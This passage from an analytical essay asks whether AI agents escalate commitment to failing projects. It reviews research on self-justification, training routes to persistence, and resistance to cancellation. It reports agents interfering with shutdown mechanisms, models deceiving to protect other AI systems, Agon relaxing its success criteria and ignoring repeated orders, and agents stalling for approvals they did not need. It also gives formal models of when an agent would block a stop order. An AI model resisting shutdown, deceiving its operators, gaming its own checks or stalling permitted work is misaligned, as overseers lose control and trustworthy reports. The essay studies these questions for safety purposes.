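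Cummins and colleagues rejected even this weaker claim in a published commentary, *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*. They repeated the first study three times. In some runs GPT-4o wrote the essay, as before, and in others the experimenters supplied one in the user's message. The ratings of Putin shifted in the direction of the essay, whoever had written it. A model that has only read an essay has no action of its own to justify, so self-justification isn't needed to explain the basic shift.

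The commentary also argues, too strongly, that a model does not meaningfully distinguish text it wrote from text a user supplied, because both become part of the same context. Chat systems mark which messages come from the user and which from the model, and a model can learn to treat them differently. Gemma apparently responded to a sentence about who had given an answer. More importantly, Cummins and colleagues repeated the study without the comparison between choosing and obeying, so their result does not explain the extra third.

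Lehr and colleagues answered in *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025) that they had new data invalidating the criticism and had never claimed the model was sentient. A third group could best settle the matter by repeating the second study with both kinds of authorship.

Even if the effect of choice is real, it has explanations that do not involve a self. Offering a choice also slightly raised ratings of Putin after the unrelated essay, so the wording had some effect of its own. The story about having too many essays of one kind is standard in human dissonance experiments, and GPT-4o may have recognized it. Bose found that naming an experiment can be enough to make a model reproduce its result.

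Another possible explanation is that choosing an essay is evidence of the writer's views. Someone who volunteers to praise Putin probably likes him more than someone who does it because he was told to. A model that has learned to predict what a writer will say next should therefore predict higher ratings of Putin when the writer chose the essay freely. It would reproduce the human result even if it felt no discomfort and had no need to defend its decision.

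### Whether the model defends its choices or continues its text

The narrow form of the continuation account holds that earlier text makes later text more likely to go the same way, regardless of who wrote the earlier text or why. Its predictions differ from those of self-justification in each of the comparisons so far.

| What changes | Self-justification predicts | Narrow continuation predicts | Result |
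| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whose dead-end searches they were | More switching from another's work | No difference | No detected difference, with little room for one in most models |
| Whose latitude answer it was | Fewer changes to one's own answer | No difference | Fewer changes to one's own answer, but the prompts also differed on accuracy |
| Who wrote the essay | A shift after writing it, and little after only reading it | A shift in both cases | A shift in both cases |
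| Whether the model chose the essay | A larger shift after a choice | No difference | A shift about a third larger after a choice |

Neither account fits all four rows. The words "your original answer" and "freely choose" are also part of the context, and counting them would make the continuation account fit. But everything a model does in a conversation depends on its context, so this version of the account would fit any result and explain nothing.

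A more useful version adds that speakers in a text usually agree with themselves. A character in a story who says that a city lies at 25 degrees north will probably say so again a page later, while a different character might not. A model that has learned this regularity would stand by an answer labelled as its own and more readily change one labelled as another model's. It would also rate Putin more warmly after "choosing" to praise him. This version also helps explain why it might make no difference to search agents whose searches they continue. Unlike changing an answer, trying a different archive doesn't contradict anything a researcher has said before.

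*Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of a related bias that also needs no motive. The study measured how much more readily models credited good features to a chosen option than to a rejected one. The gap was 0.32 for GPT-4o mini, 0.12 for GPT-4o, 0.07 for Qwen3 235B and 0.06 for DeepSeek R1, with zero meaning no bias. The paper attributes the gap to training text in which praise usually accompanies the chosen option. On this view, the bias depends on an option being labelled "chosen", and it should appear whoever made the choice.

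Zhuang and colleagues then trained the models further on 2,500 examples, some of which described the same feature once as part of a chosen option and once as part of a rejected one. The gap shrank to between −0.07 and 0.03. This fits quite well with the bias being a learned association, although successful retraining doesn't prove where a bias came from.

Agreeing with one's earlier statements is still a form of commitment, and it could make an agent stick with a bad plan. Unlike self-justification, it does not depend on the earlier choice having failed. None of the experiments with searches, latitudes or essays varied ownership and failure together. In the one experiment that did, on o4-mini, the model supported a failing choice slightly less when the choice was its own. This result and the models' overreaction to criticism make self-justification the less likely explanation for now, even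 though some models plainly respond differently depending on whose answer they are reading.

A better experiment would combine the two designs. The agent would work on a task long enough to form a plan and write that it expects the plan to succeed. The experimenter would then give the complete record, including the tool calls, to fresh copies of the same model, and tell some of them that the work was theirs and others that another equally accurate agent had done it. Half of each group would learn that the plan was failing and half that it was going well. If the copies simply continue the record, being told who did the work should make no difference. If they tend to agree with their own statements, the copies told that the work was theirs should stick to the plan more in both cases. If they are justifying themselves, that difference should appear mainly when the plan is failing.

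## Where in training a human pattern of persistence could come from

Models that stand by answers labelled as their own may have learned this from text, in which speakers usually agree with themselves. But training could also make an agent persistent in ways that have little to do with human habits. There are three main routes:

- In pre-training, the model learns to predict what people do when their projects fail, and later makes similar decisions itself.
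- The model takes on a character that its post-training or its prompt suggests, such as a loyal project leader, and acts as that character would.
- Developers reward the model for finished tasks, and it learns to keep going because stopping never earned anything. No human example is necessary, just as mice can show a sunk-cost effect without having read about one.

| Route | When persistence would appear | What would change it | Effect of more past work, if the prospects stay the same |
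| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation | In pre-training | Different pre-training text | More persistence, as in people |
| Character | In post-training, or when the model reads its prompt | A different role or different examples | Depends on the character |
| Reward | When developers reward results | Rewards for stopping when a task can't be done | None |

The routes also differ in what they predict about an order to stop. Imitation gives no clear prediction, because some people in texts obey such orders, while others argue with them or evade them. A model playing a loyal project leader might resist an order that it would follow when playing an obedient assistant. Reward for finished tasks would encourage resistance mainly if the model had earned rewards in training by getting around obstacles and then treated the order as another obstacle.

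### What human text teaches about failing projects

Pre-training rewards a model only for predicting the next words, not for making good decisions. If a story describes a woman who has put her savings into a failing restaurant, the best prediction may be that she borrows more, whereas in an exam question about the same restaurant, it is that she should ignore the money she has lost. A model can learn both patterns, and its answer will then depend on which kind of text the prompt resembles.

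Suppose that owners in stories carry on 80 per cent of the time, and that written advice favors carrying on in 10 per cent of cases. If $w$ is the weight that the model gives to being in a story, it continues with probability

$$P(\text{continue}) = 0.8w + 0.1(1 - w)$$

which is 17 per cent when $w = 0.1$ and 73 per cent when $w = 0.9$. The numbers are invented, but the same model could look sensible in one test and stubborn in the next. This fits the conclusion of Barkett and colleagues that models do not automatically inherit every human bias, and that escalation in them depends on context, such as the role that a prompt gives them.

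Human habits could also enter during post-training. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* expects biases to "creep into" models partly because people write the instructions and rate the answers used at this stage. But learning from human choices does not reliably produce human persistence, since Centaur learned from them and still gave up its goals too early in the fishing game.

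Warnings in text may not help much either. Huang and colleagues found that prompts meant to counteract bias made three models slightly less accurate on judgment tasks, although similar prompts greatly reduced the models' tendency to pick the first option in a list. None of the judgment tasks varied sunk costs, so the result only hints that a model can be exposed to good advice without following it.

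### Exchanging the fine-tuning data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tried to find out which stage of training produces cognitive biases. They used two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, which had been through pre-training only. Each already had a fine-tuned version, which its developers had trained further on examples of instructions and good responses. OLMo's examples came from Tulu-2, a collection of conversations between users and an assistant, and T5's came from Flan, which covers more than 1,000 language tasks.

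Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned each base model on both collections, a method they call "cross-tuning". They ran each combination three times with different random settings, producing 12 models, and scored each one on 32 biases. If the fine-tuning data creates the biases, models trained on Flan should have similar biases whatever their base model, but if pre-training creates them, the OLMo models should have similar biases whatever their fine-tuning data.

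To measure resemblance, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space and calculated the distances between points.

| Models grouped by | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups | Extra distance between groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 1.183 | 1.327 | 12% |
| Fine-tuning data | 1.235 | 1.282 | 4% |
| Random groups | 1.253 | 1.267 | 1% |

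Models with the same base were more alike than models with the same fine-tuning data. Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in six models that other teams had built from Llama 2 and Mistral. But the groups of models overlap heavily, and the fine-tuning data also had a smaller but significant effect in a finer analysis of answers to individual scenarios. The base models differ in architecture as well as in training text, so the study doesn't show that the result comes from human writing in particular.

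Escalation of commitment was among the 32 biases, but sunk cost was not. The list describes escalation as persisting "due to prior investment", but the test, taken from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, varies only who made the earlier decision. The next table compares scores for escalation and two other biases. Belief bias here means judging a logically valid argument by whether its conclusion is believable, and status-quo bias means preferring the existing arrangement. Each score is an average over three models, on a scale from −1 to 1.

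| Base model | Fine-tuning data | Belief bias | Status-quo bias | Escalation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo | Tulu-2 | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.06 |
| OLMo | Flan | −0.23 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| T5 | Tulu-2 | 0.08 | −0.02 | 0.01 |
| T5 | Flan | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.04 |

Changing the base model moves the belief bias score by about 0.3, while changing the fine-tuning data moves it by at most 0.03, which fits the pattern the paper's title suggests. Belief bias is a favorable example, because Itzhak and colleagues chose it for the experiment after the two original fine-tuned models differed on it.

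The escalation scores show no similar pattern. Itzhak and colleagues treat any score between −0.088 and 0.088 as indistinguishable from zero, and all four averages fall inside that range. Averaged over the two collections of data, the base models' scores differ by only 0.005. The study can't locate the origin of a bias that the models barely show, so its conclusion about pre-training does not extend to escalation.

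Status-quo bias is more closely related to persistence than belief bias is, and chance had a large effect on it. The three models that combined OLMo with Tulu-2 differed only in their random settings, but they scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27. A developer who trained only one of them could have reached opposite conclusions about status-quo bias, depending on which one it was.

Even belief bias did not come from pre-training alone. The T5 base model scored −0.03 and the developers' fine-tuned version scored 0.50, while OLMo went from 0.04 to −0.32. Fine-tuning brought out a bias that was barely visible in either base model, and it did so in opposite directions. Itzhak and colleagues explain this by supposing that pre-training leaves a "latent" bias. If they are right, a base model with no measurable tendency to persist could still develop one later.

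The experiment also used only fine-tuning on written examples, so it says nothing about persistence that comes from rewards.

### Small datasets and attitudes to shutdown

Tulu-2 and Flan are broad collections that nobody designed to change a bias. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for small datasets that read like ordinary training data but change a model's behavior in some unrelated way. In one of the paper's methods, a program generates datasets of about 150 examples from written descriptions, fine-tunes a small model on each, scores the results, and makes variations of the highest-scoring descriptions.

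One study collected 6,575 datasets for eight target behaviors, including resisting shutdown. Many of the datasets had the same effect on other models. Machine-learning researchers who read examples from 64 of the datasets correctly predicted the resulting behavior in 63 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing.

These results come from a model's written answers, which another model judged, so they show its stated attitude but not what an agent would do if somebody tried to stop it. A dataset qualified if it raised the behavior above the base model's normal range and produced at least three answers that showed it, so some of the effects may be small. Because the search kept only datasets that worked, it shows that such side effects are possible but not how common they are. They do also happen by accident, as when Ye and colleagues report that a dataset about business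 skills made Claude Opus 4.7 less honest, and that this was discovered only after the model's release.

One explanation is that models adopt characters. Ye and colleagues describe earlier work in which training on outdated bird names led a model to answer as if it were living in the 19th century. Training examples might similarly suggest a proud or defiant speaker, and the model might then answer questions about shutdown as that speaker would. Ye and colleagues also list rival explanations and offer their datasets as a way to test them.

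None of this requires past investment. Fine-tuning could make a model more opposed to shutdown without making it any more attached to work it has already done.

### Rewards for finished tasks

Suppose that an agent in training earns 1 for a correct finished result, loses $c$ for an incorrect one, and earns $r$ for correctly reporting that it cannot do the task. If $p$ is the chance that continuing will succeed, the agent does better to continue when

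$$p - (1 - p)c > r$$

If developers reward only finished work, $r$ and $c$ are both zero, and the agent should continue whenever it has any chance of finishing. With $r = 0.25$ and $c = 0.5$, it should continue only if that chance is above 50 per cent.

This rule does not include past work. But past work can raise $p$, so an agent that follows the rule could seem to show a completion effect.

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents hold back when they should not act. It used 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. One task in each pair is sound, and the other is identical except for a single change that should make the agent refuse or ask for clarification. In one pair, the agent has to summarise the approved 2024 draft of a law, but in the changed version the official registry lists the 2025 draft as the approved one. An agent that always acts gets half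 the tasks right but no complete pairs.

| Model | Correct when it should act | Correct when it should abstain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average of 17 models | 80.6% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% |

On average, the models were 21 points more accurate at acting than at abstaining, and Claude Opus 4.7 was the only one that did better at abstaining. In 97 of the pairs, the agent could discover the problem only after starting work. In 74 per cent of the failures to abstain on those pairs, the agent had already received the warning sign from one of its tools and carried on.

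The gap between the models' accuracy at acting and at abstaining exaggerates how often agents pressed ahead. Liu and colleagues counted an abstention as correct only if the agent also told the user about it. In 17.8 per cent of the runs that called for abstention, the agent took no forbidden action but didn't say that it was declining, which is a fault in an assistant but not persistence. Adding these to the 59.9 per cent of runs that were fully correct gives about 78 per cent, close to the models' accuracy at acting.

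The benchmark also doesn't show that rewards caused the gap. Liu and colleagues tested finished models and did not vary the training, though they cite an argument by Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian that judging agents only on completed tasks makes them too compliant. Newer Claude and Gemini models were better at abstaining than older ones, by 13 and 22 points, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models were better at acting and worse at abstaining. More capable models are therefore not consistently better or worse at abstaining, and developers' training choices may explain the difference.

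In a direct test, the experimenter would reward some copies of one model only for finishing tasks, and others also for correctly reporting that a task was impossible. All the copies, and the original model without this training, would then face the same unpromising task after different amounts of past work. If rewards cause persistence, the copies rewarded only for finishing should persist most, regardless of how much work they had done. If the model learned persistence from human text, more past work should increase it even in the original.

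### Agents that give up early

*AGON* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes three months of using Agon, an automated research system, in more than ten scientific fields. Agon divides a project among language-model agents that act as scientists, programmers and reviewers. Its developers list "premature abandonment" among its faults, and persistence is not their main complaint. When a first experiment gives a negative result, the system concludes that the idea is infeasible. A human researcher would suspect a bug, because first experiments rarely work.

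After repeated failures, the system sometimes stopped and waited for a human decision it did not need, which once wasted a whole night of computing. At other times, it declared a project ready to write up before the main experiments were finished.

This is nearly the opposite of escalation, but the evidence is the developers' observations rather than a controlled test. They don't report how often each fault occurred or compare Agon with human researchers on the same projects. Agon can assign different models to different roles, so the fault may lie in one model or in the instructions that connect them. The paper is inconsistent about how serious premature abandonment is. One table lists it as visible and fixable with an extra round of review, while another lists it among the faults that the system can neither detect nor fix.

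The same developers also describe the reverse problem. When an approach gave mediocre results, Agon often kept training with the same method and settings until a human had ordered it more than once to try something else. When an algorithm kept failing, Agon sometimes relaxed its definition of success, in one case accepting a tracking error of five metres.

Training that rewards finished work might explain some of these faults together. An agent that has learned to deliver something could abandon a difficult experiment, lower its standard and write the paper, since each of these brings a finished product closer. It would persist in producing a result, but might easily drop the idea it started with. This wouldn't explain why an agent stops and waits all night, and Sun and colleagues did not test any explanation of this kind.

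## Which human causes apply to an AI agent and which do not

Asking whether agents escalate in general is not very useful, because an agent that gives up its ideas easily may still insist on delivering a result. People escalate for several separate reasons, each of which depends on a particular feature of the decider. The table compares those features with their nearest equivalents in a language-model agent. "Missing" means no experiment on models has isolated the cause.

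| Cause in people | What it requires | Nearest counterpart in an agent | Evidence from models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Responsibility for the first choice | An earlier choice of one's own, and a wish to defend it if it fails | A record labelled as its own work | Mostly against |
| Money already spent | Knowledge of the spending, and reluctance to waste it | A record of its steps, which somebody else paid for | Against a large effect, missing for a small one |
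| Nearness to completion | A definite end, and a wish to reach it | A task with an end, and training that rewarded finished work | Missing |
| Accountability for outcomes | Someone who will judge the result, and something to lose | Past rewards, or a role with a job at risk | Weakly for a role, missing for rewards |
| Career and private information | A future after the project, and knowledge that others lack | Knowledge of its own work, but usually no career | Missing |
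| Organisational support | People whose jobs or plans depend on the project | Users and other agents that rely on its output | Missing |

### Earlier choices, past spending and unfinished work

Researchers have tested responsibility more than any other cause on the list, and models have mostly not shown the human pattern of committing more to a failing choice they made themselves. For example, o4-mini gave a failing division slightly less money when it had chosen that division itself. Some models stand by an answer because it is labeled as their own, but *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) suggests that the label takes effect too early to count as self-justification.

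That study gave models a position they had not favored on a moral question, and attributed it to the model's own past judgment, to the user or to another AI. Models adopted the position far more often when the prompt called it their own, although this effect was much weaker in newer models. Models that adopted the position went on to defend it, but how they had come to adopt it did not predict whether they would keep it after a counter-argument. The attribution had therefore stopped mattering by the stage that corresponds to bad news, which is when self-justification should matter most.

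Models also seem to differ from people in how failure affects their judgments of responsibility. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), pairs of agents made joint decisions about risk and then judged how responsible they were for the result. People give more weight to the difference between their own choice and their partner's after a failure, but the agents gave it more weight after a success. This is only indirect evidence, because judging responsibility is not the same as investing, and the experimenters had assigned the agents their attitudes to risk. Still, self-justification depends on failure mattering most to whoever made the decision, which was not true of these agents.

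An agent's record lists the steps it has taken, which is the information a sunk-cost effect needs. The agent did not pay for those steps, but people respond to other people's spending too, so that difference alone does not rule the effect out. The results from Bose's scenarios are consistent with an effect of at most about 2.3 percentage points, but they do not rule out a small effect in decisions where the options are more evenly matched.

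The escalation test in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* never mentions sunk costs, though Huang and colleagues write that the paper found models recommending failing projects when the prompt mentioned such costs.

Nearness to completion is the human cause most likely to have a counterpart in AI agents, because developers reward finished tasks and many tasks have a clear end. The fishing game could have tested this, since people held on more stubbornly as their nets filled. However, *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* gives each model one overall persistence score and does not report whether persistence rose with the catch. The data are available on request, so someone could probably check this without rerunning the game.

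### Judges, careers and people who depend on the work

Accountability affects managers because they expect to be judged later. Training has already shaped an AI agent before its task begins, and the agent may act the same way whether or not anyone will judge this particular result.

One way to test this difference is to promise an agent that nobody will blame it for a failure. The same promise removes a reason for a manager to continue. It should change the agent's behavior if the agent persists because of a role in its prompt, but have little effect if it persists because of past rewards. The o4-mini experiment with a vice-president whose job was at risk had no control group, so it is only weak evidence that roles matter. Incentives in the task can also affect what agents do. The agents in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* were more willing to compromise when doing so increased their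 rewards.

A manager who hides a failing project to protect their reputation has to know something their superiors don't and stand to benefit from that reputation later. An AI agent often has private information, since it may have processed fifty failed tests while its operator has seen only a two-line summary. It usually doesn't stand to benefit later, because its run ends with the task and it has no promotion to gain. Developers may replace a model that often fails, but that gives the agent a motive only if it cares what happens to the model after the run, whereas a manager can be assumed to care about their own career.

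An agent's information is also easier to obtain, because its operator can keep every search, edit and test result and have a person or another program read them. Suffolk County would have learned a lot from a comparable record of LILCO's internal forecasts.

Organisational support for a project depends on people or systems that would suffer if it ended. An agent's project can have these, and Tewari treats other parties' reliance on a plan as a legitimate reason to keep it. But most objections to cancellation are likely to come from the people. A manager who has spent a year and a large budget on an agent's project may refuse to cancel it even if the agent would stop at once. The human research applies directly to that manager, regardless of what models inherit from humans.

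### From wanting to continue to blocking a stop

An agent affected by all six causes might still not resist cancellation. Thorstad describes a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that gives conditions under which an agent would resist. In Thornley's model, an agent can leave a shutdown button alone or make it less likely that someone will press it. Under six assumptions, the agent will make a press less likely if it prefers what it expects to happen without one. One assumption is that the agent cares only about what happens afterwards, not about whether it has interfered with the button.

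A simplified version shows where past work could come in. Suppose a cancellation will take effect with probability $g$ if the agent does nothing, and with a lower probability $f$ if it interferes. As before, $V$ is the value of continuing and $s$ the extra weight on past work. Let $k$ be the weight of anything that counts against interfering, such as training to respect its operators' decisions. The agent interferes with a cancellation only if

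$$(g - f)(V + s) > k$$

If $g = 0.9$, $f = 0.4$, $V = 2$ and $s = 1$, the left side is 1.5. Without the extra weight on past work, it is 1. If $k$ is 1.2, the agent blocks the cancellation only because of that extra weight. If $k$ is 5, the agent accepts the cancellation with or without it. Thornley's assumption about interference amounts to setting $k$ at zero.

Experiments on persistence can be used to roughly estimate $V + s$ but not $k$, so even a perfect measurement of an agent's sunk-cost effect would not be enough to predict its resistance to cancellation.

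An order to stop can also change $V$, because it is evidence about whether anybody wants the work. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that human power to override an agent is a disadvantage to the agent whatever its goal, but accepts that it can be an advantage if the agent is unsure what its goal should be. This exception comes from the off-switch game, a model by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in which an uncertain agent gains by leaving its operators able to switch it off, since they know something about what it should be doing.

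In a hypothetical example, finished work is worth 10 if the operators want it and −10 if they do not, and stopping is worth 0. The table gives the agent's expected result.

| Agent's confidence that the work is wanted | Carry on regardless | Let operators decide, if they are always right | Let operators decide, if they are wrong 20% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 7.5 |

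If its operators are wrong a fifth of the time, the agent does better to let them decide when it is 70 per cent confident in its own judgment, but to ignore them when it is 95 per cent confident.

An agent's resistance to cancellation could grow during a long task without any sunk-cost effect. If the agent took weeks without an objection as a sign of approval, it would become more confident that the work was worthwhile and have less reason to defer. Repeated failures should make it less confident. It would therefore accept cancellation most readily when its project was failing, which is when self-justification makes people hold on hardest.

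Whether real agents behave like this depends on their training. *The Veto Variable* reports AI researcher Paul Christiano's suggestion that deference could become stable if training rewards it and penalises avoiding shutdown. It adds that no result yet settles whether training tends to produce stable deference or an agent that protects its goals.

### Interests, allies and control of information

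Managers who resist cancellation usually have something to lose, people who will help them, and some control over what their superiors know. LILCO had money to recover, Taurus had supporters who brought it back after its first cancellation, and loan officers could keep a borrower's risk rating more favorable than it should have been.

An agent's only obvious interest is its assigned goal, but that might be enough to make it resist cancellation, even without pride or a career to protect. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) points out that an agent must overcome setbacks to be useful on a long project. If it treats an order to stop as another setback, it will try to overcome that too. In the inequality above, $k$ is zero for such an agent because it doesn't distinguish the order from a missing file or a broken program.

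Other agents could in principle be an AI agent's allies. OECD's *Frontier AI Models Exhibit Peer-Preservation, Defy Shutdown Orders* (2026) summarises research at two University of California campuses in which models acted deceptively to prevent the shutdown of other AI systems. The summary is machine-generated, so it only weakly supports any detailed claim. Protecting another system is also different from protecting one's own investment, and it could happen before either system had done any work.

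Of the ways people keep failing projects going, controlling information is the one most available to an AI agent, because operators often depend on the agent's own account of its progress. When Agon relaxed its definition of success, its developers could have mistaken a failing project for a successful one, and a project that appears to be succeeding is unlikely to be cancelled. A manager would probably have to know the truth to mislead the board in this way, but an agent could mislead its operators without any motive, through a bad habit in how it scores its own work.

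Similar behavior does not need a similar cause. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter et al., 2026) found that some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism when they had an unfinished task. This resembles a manager protecting a project, but *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* traced the behavior in the same setting to ambiguous instructions and conflicting goals, and found that clearer instructions removed it. The paper does not claim that clear instructions would always be enough. Thorstad adds that a single task is a poor basis for broad conclusions.

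The cause of resistance still matters for predicting when it will occur. If an agent resists because it misunderstands an order, its resistance should depend on the order's wording rather than on how much work it has done. An agent that treats orders as obstacles might resist as much at the start of its work as at the end. Only some causes, such as a sunk-cost effect, a completion effect or growing confidence in the task, imply that resistance should increase as work accumulates. Somebody who observes resistance and assumes the human explanation would expect that increase without evidence for it.

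### Cancelling a task at different stages

No published experiment appears to have varied only how much work an agent had completed before someone else cancelled its task. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) came closest. It found that failures to stop did not rise consistently at later points in recorded work and were rarest when the agent learned that its task had been cancelled.

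This counts against a strong and general tendency for resistance to build up, but it doesn't rule out a weaker effect of progress, because a late point in a record doesn't necessarily mean that much of the work is finished. The low figure for cancelled tasks makes sense if an agent's goal is to do what somebody has asked for. Cancelling the task withdraws the request, while an order to stop may leave the agent with a request it can no longer fulfil. But a manager whose bonus depends on the project still has that reason to continue after it is cancelled.

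### Which human remedies could carry over

The remedies that helped people were setting minimum targets in advance, judging decisions by how people made them, and, under some conditions, giving the decision to someone else. Nobody appears to have compared AI agents given any of these remedies with untreated agents on a failing project.

A stopping rule should be easier to apply to an agent than to a manager. A manager who misses a target can ask for another quarter, but a program can block an agent's next action. The search agents in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* had such a rule, which made them answer after a fixed number of tool calls. The experiment did not compare limits, so it does not show whether the rule improved their decisions.

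The limit also has to suit the task, because repeated failure is a reason to stop in only some tasks. The agent should not decide whether it has met the target, given what Agon did with its own target.

Researchers have not found a way to guarantee from inside an agent that it will stop, so Perez wants regulation to rely on permissions that limit beforehand what the agent can do and on external controls that work without its cooperation. Such controls would stop an agent whatever the cause of its persistence, which is a considerable advantage while the cause is unknown, but they would not help the operator decide whether the project should continue.

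If that decision goes to a fresh copy of the same model, reading the same record, the copy may not count as a different party, because it lacks the separate career and memories that a new manager would have. Xiao and Yu detected no difference when they described earlier searches as another assistant's work, so attributing the record to another assistant is unlikely to help much.

Removing part of the record may not help either. In the potion game, researchers showed models only the most recent 12 to 120 of the game's 188 rounds. Their choices of goal changed little or not at all, and most models became less accurate because they lost information about which recipes worked. But players in the potion game have no investment to lose, so a shorter record might still help an agent with a failing project.

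A more promising arrangement would be to give a separate decision-maker the expected benefit, the remaining cost and the alternatives, and to include the project's history only where it helps to estimate them. The decision-maker could be a person who did not champion the project or another model, though o4-mini's odd answers as an adviser are a reason to test the model first.

Judging an agent by its process rather than its outcomes could mean two things. During training, developers could reward well-founded decisions to stop, which would address persistence that comes from rewards for finished work. Operators could also tell an agent how to reach its decisions, and there is some evidence on this approach from a related problem.

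When Xiao and Yu had a user suggest a wrong answer before the agent began searching, several models became much less accurate. They then added an instruction to look for evidence against the leading hypothesis. Accuracy rose by 30.1 percentage points for GLM-5 and 23.0 for Qwen3-Next, but fell by 10.5 for MiniMax M2.5, even though MiniMax opened documents with opposing evidence more often. A different instruction, to read at least one source for each candidate answer, barely changed Qwen3-Next's accuracy.

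MiniMax followed a better procedure but reached worse answers, so an operator who checked only whether it had consulted opposing evidence would have thought the instruction was working. Research on human accountability has also found mixed results. Such an instruction might help one model abandon a failing plan and do nothing for another, so an operator would have to test it on the particular model, using both projects that should stop and projects that should continue.
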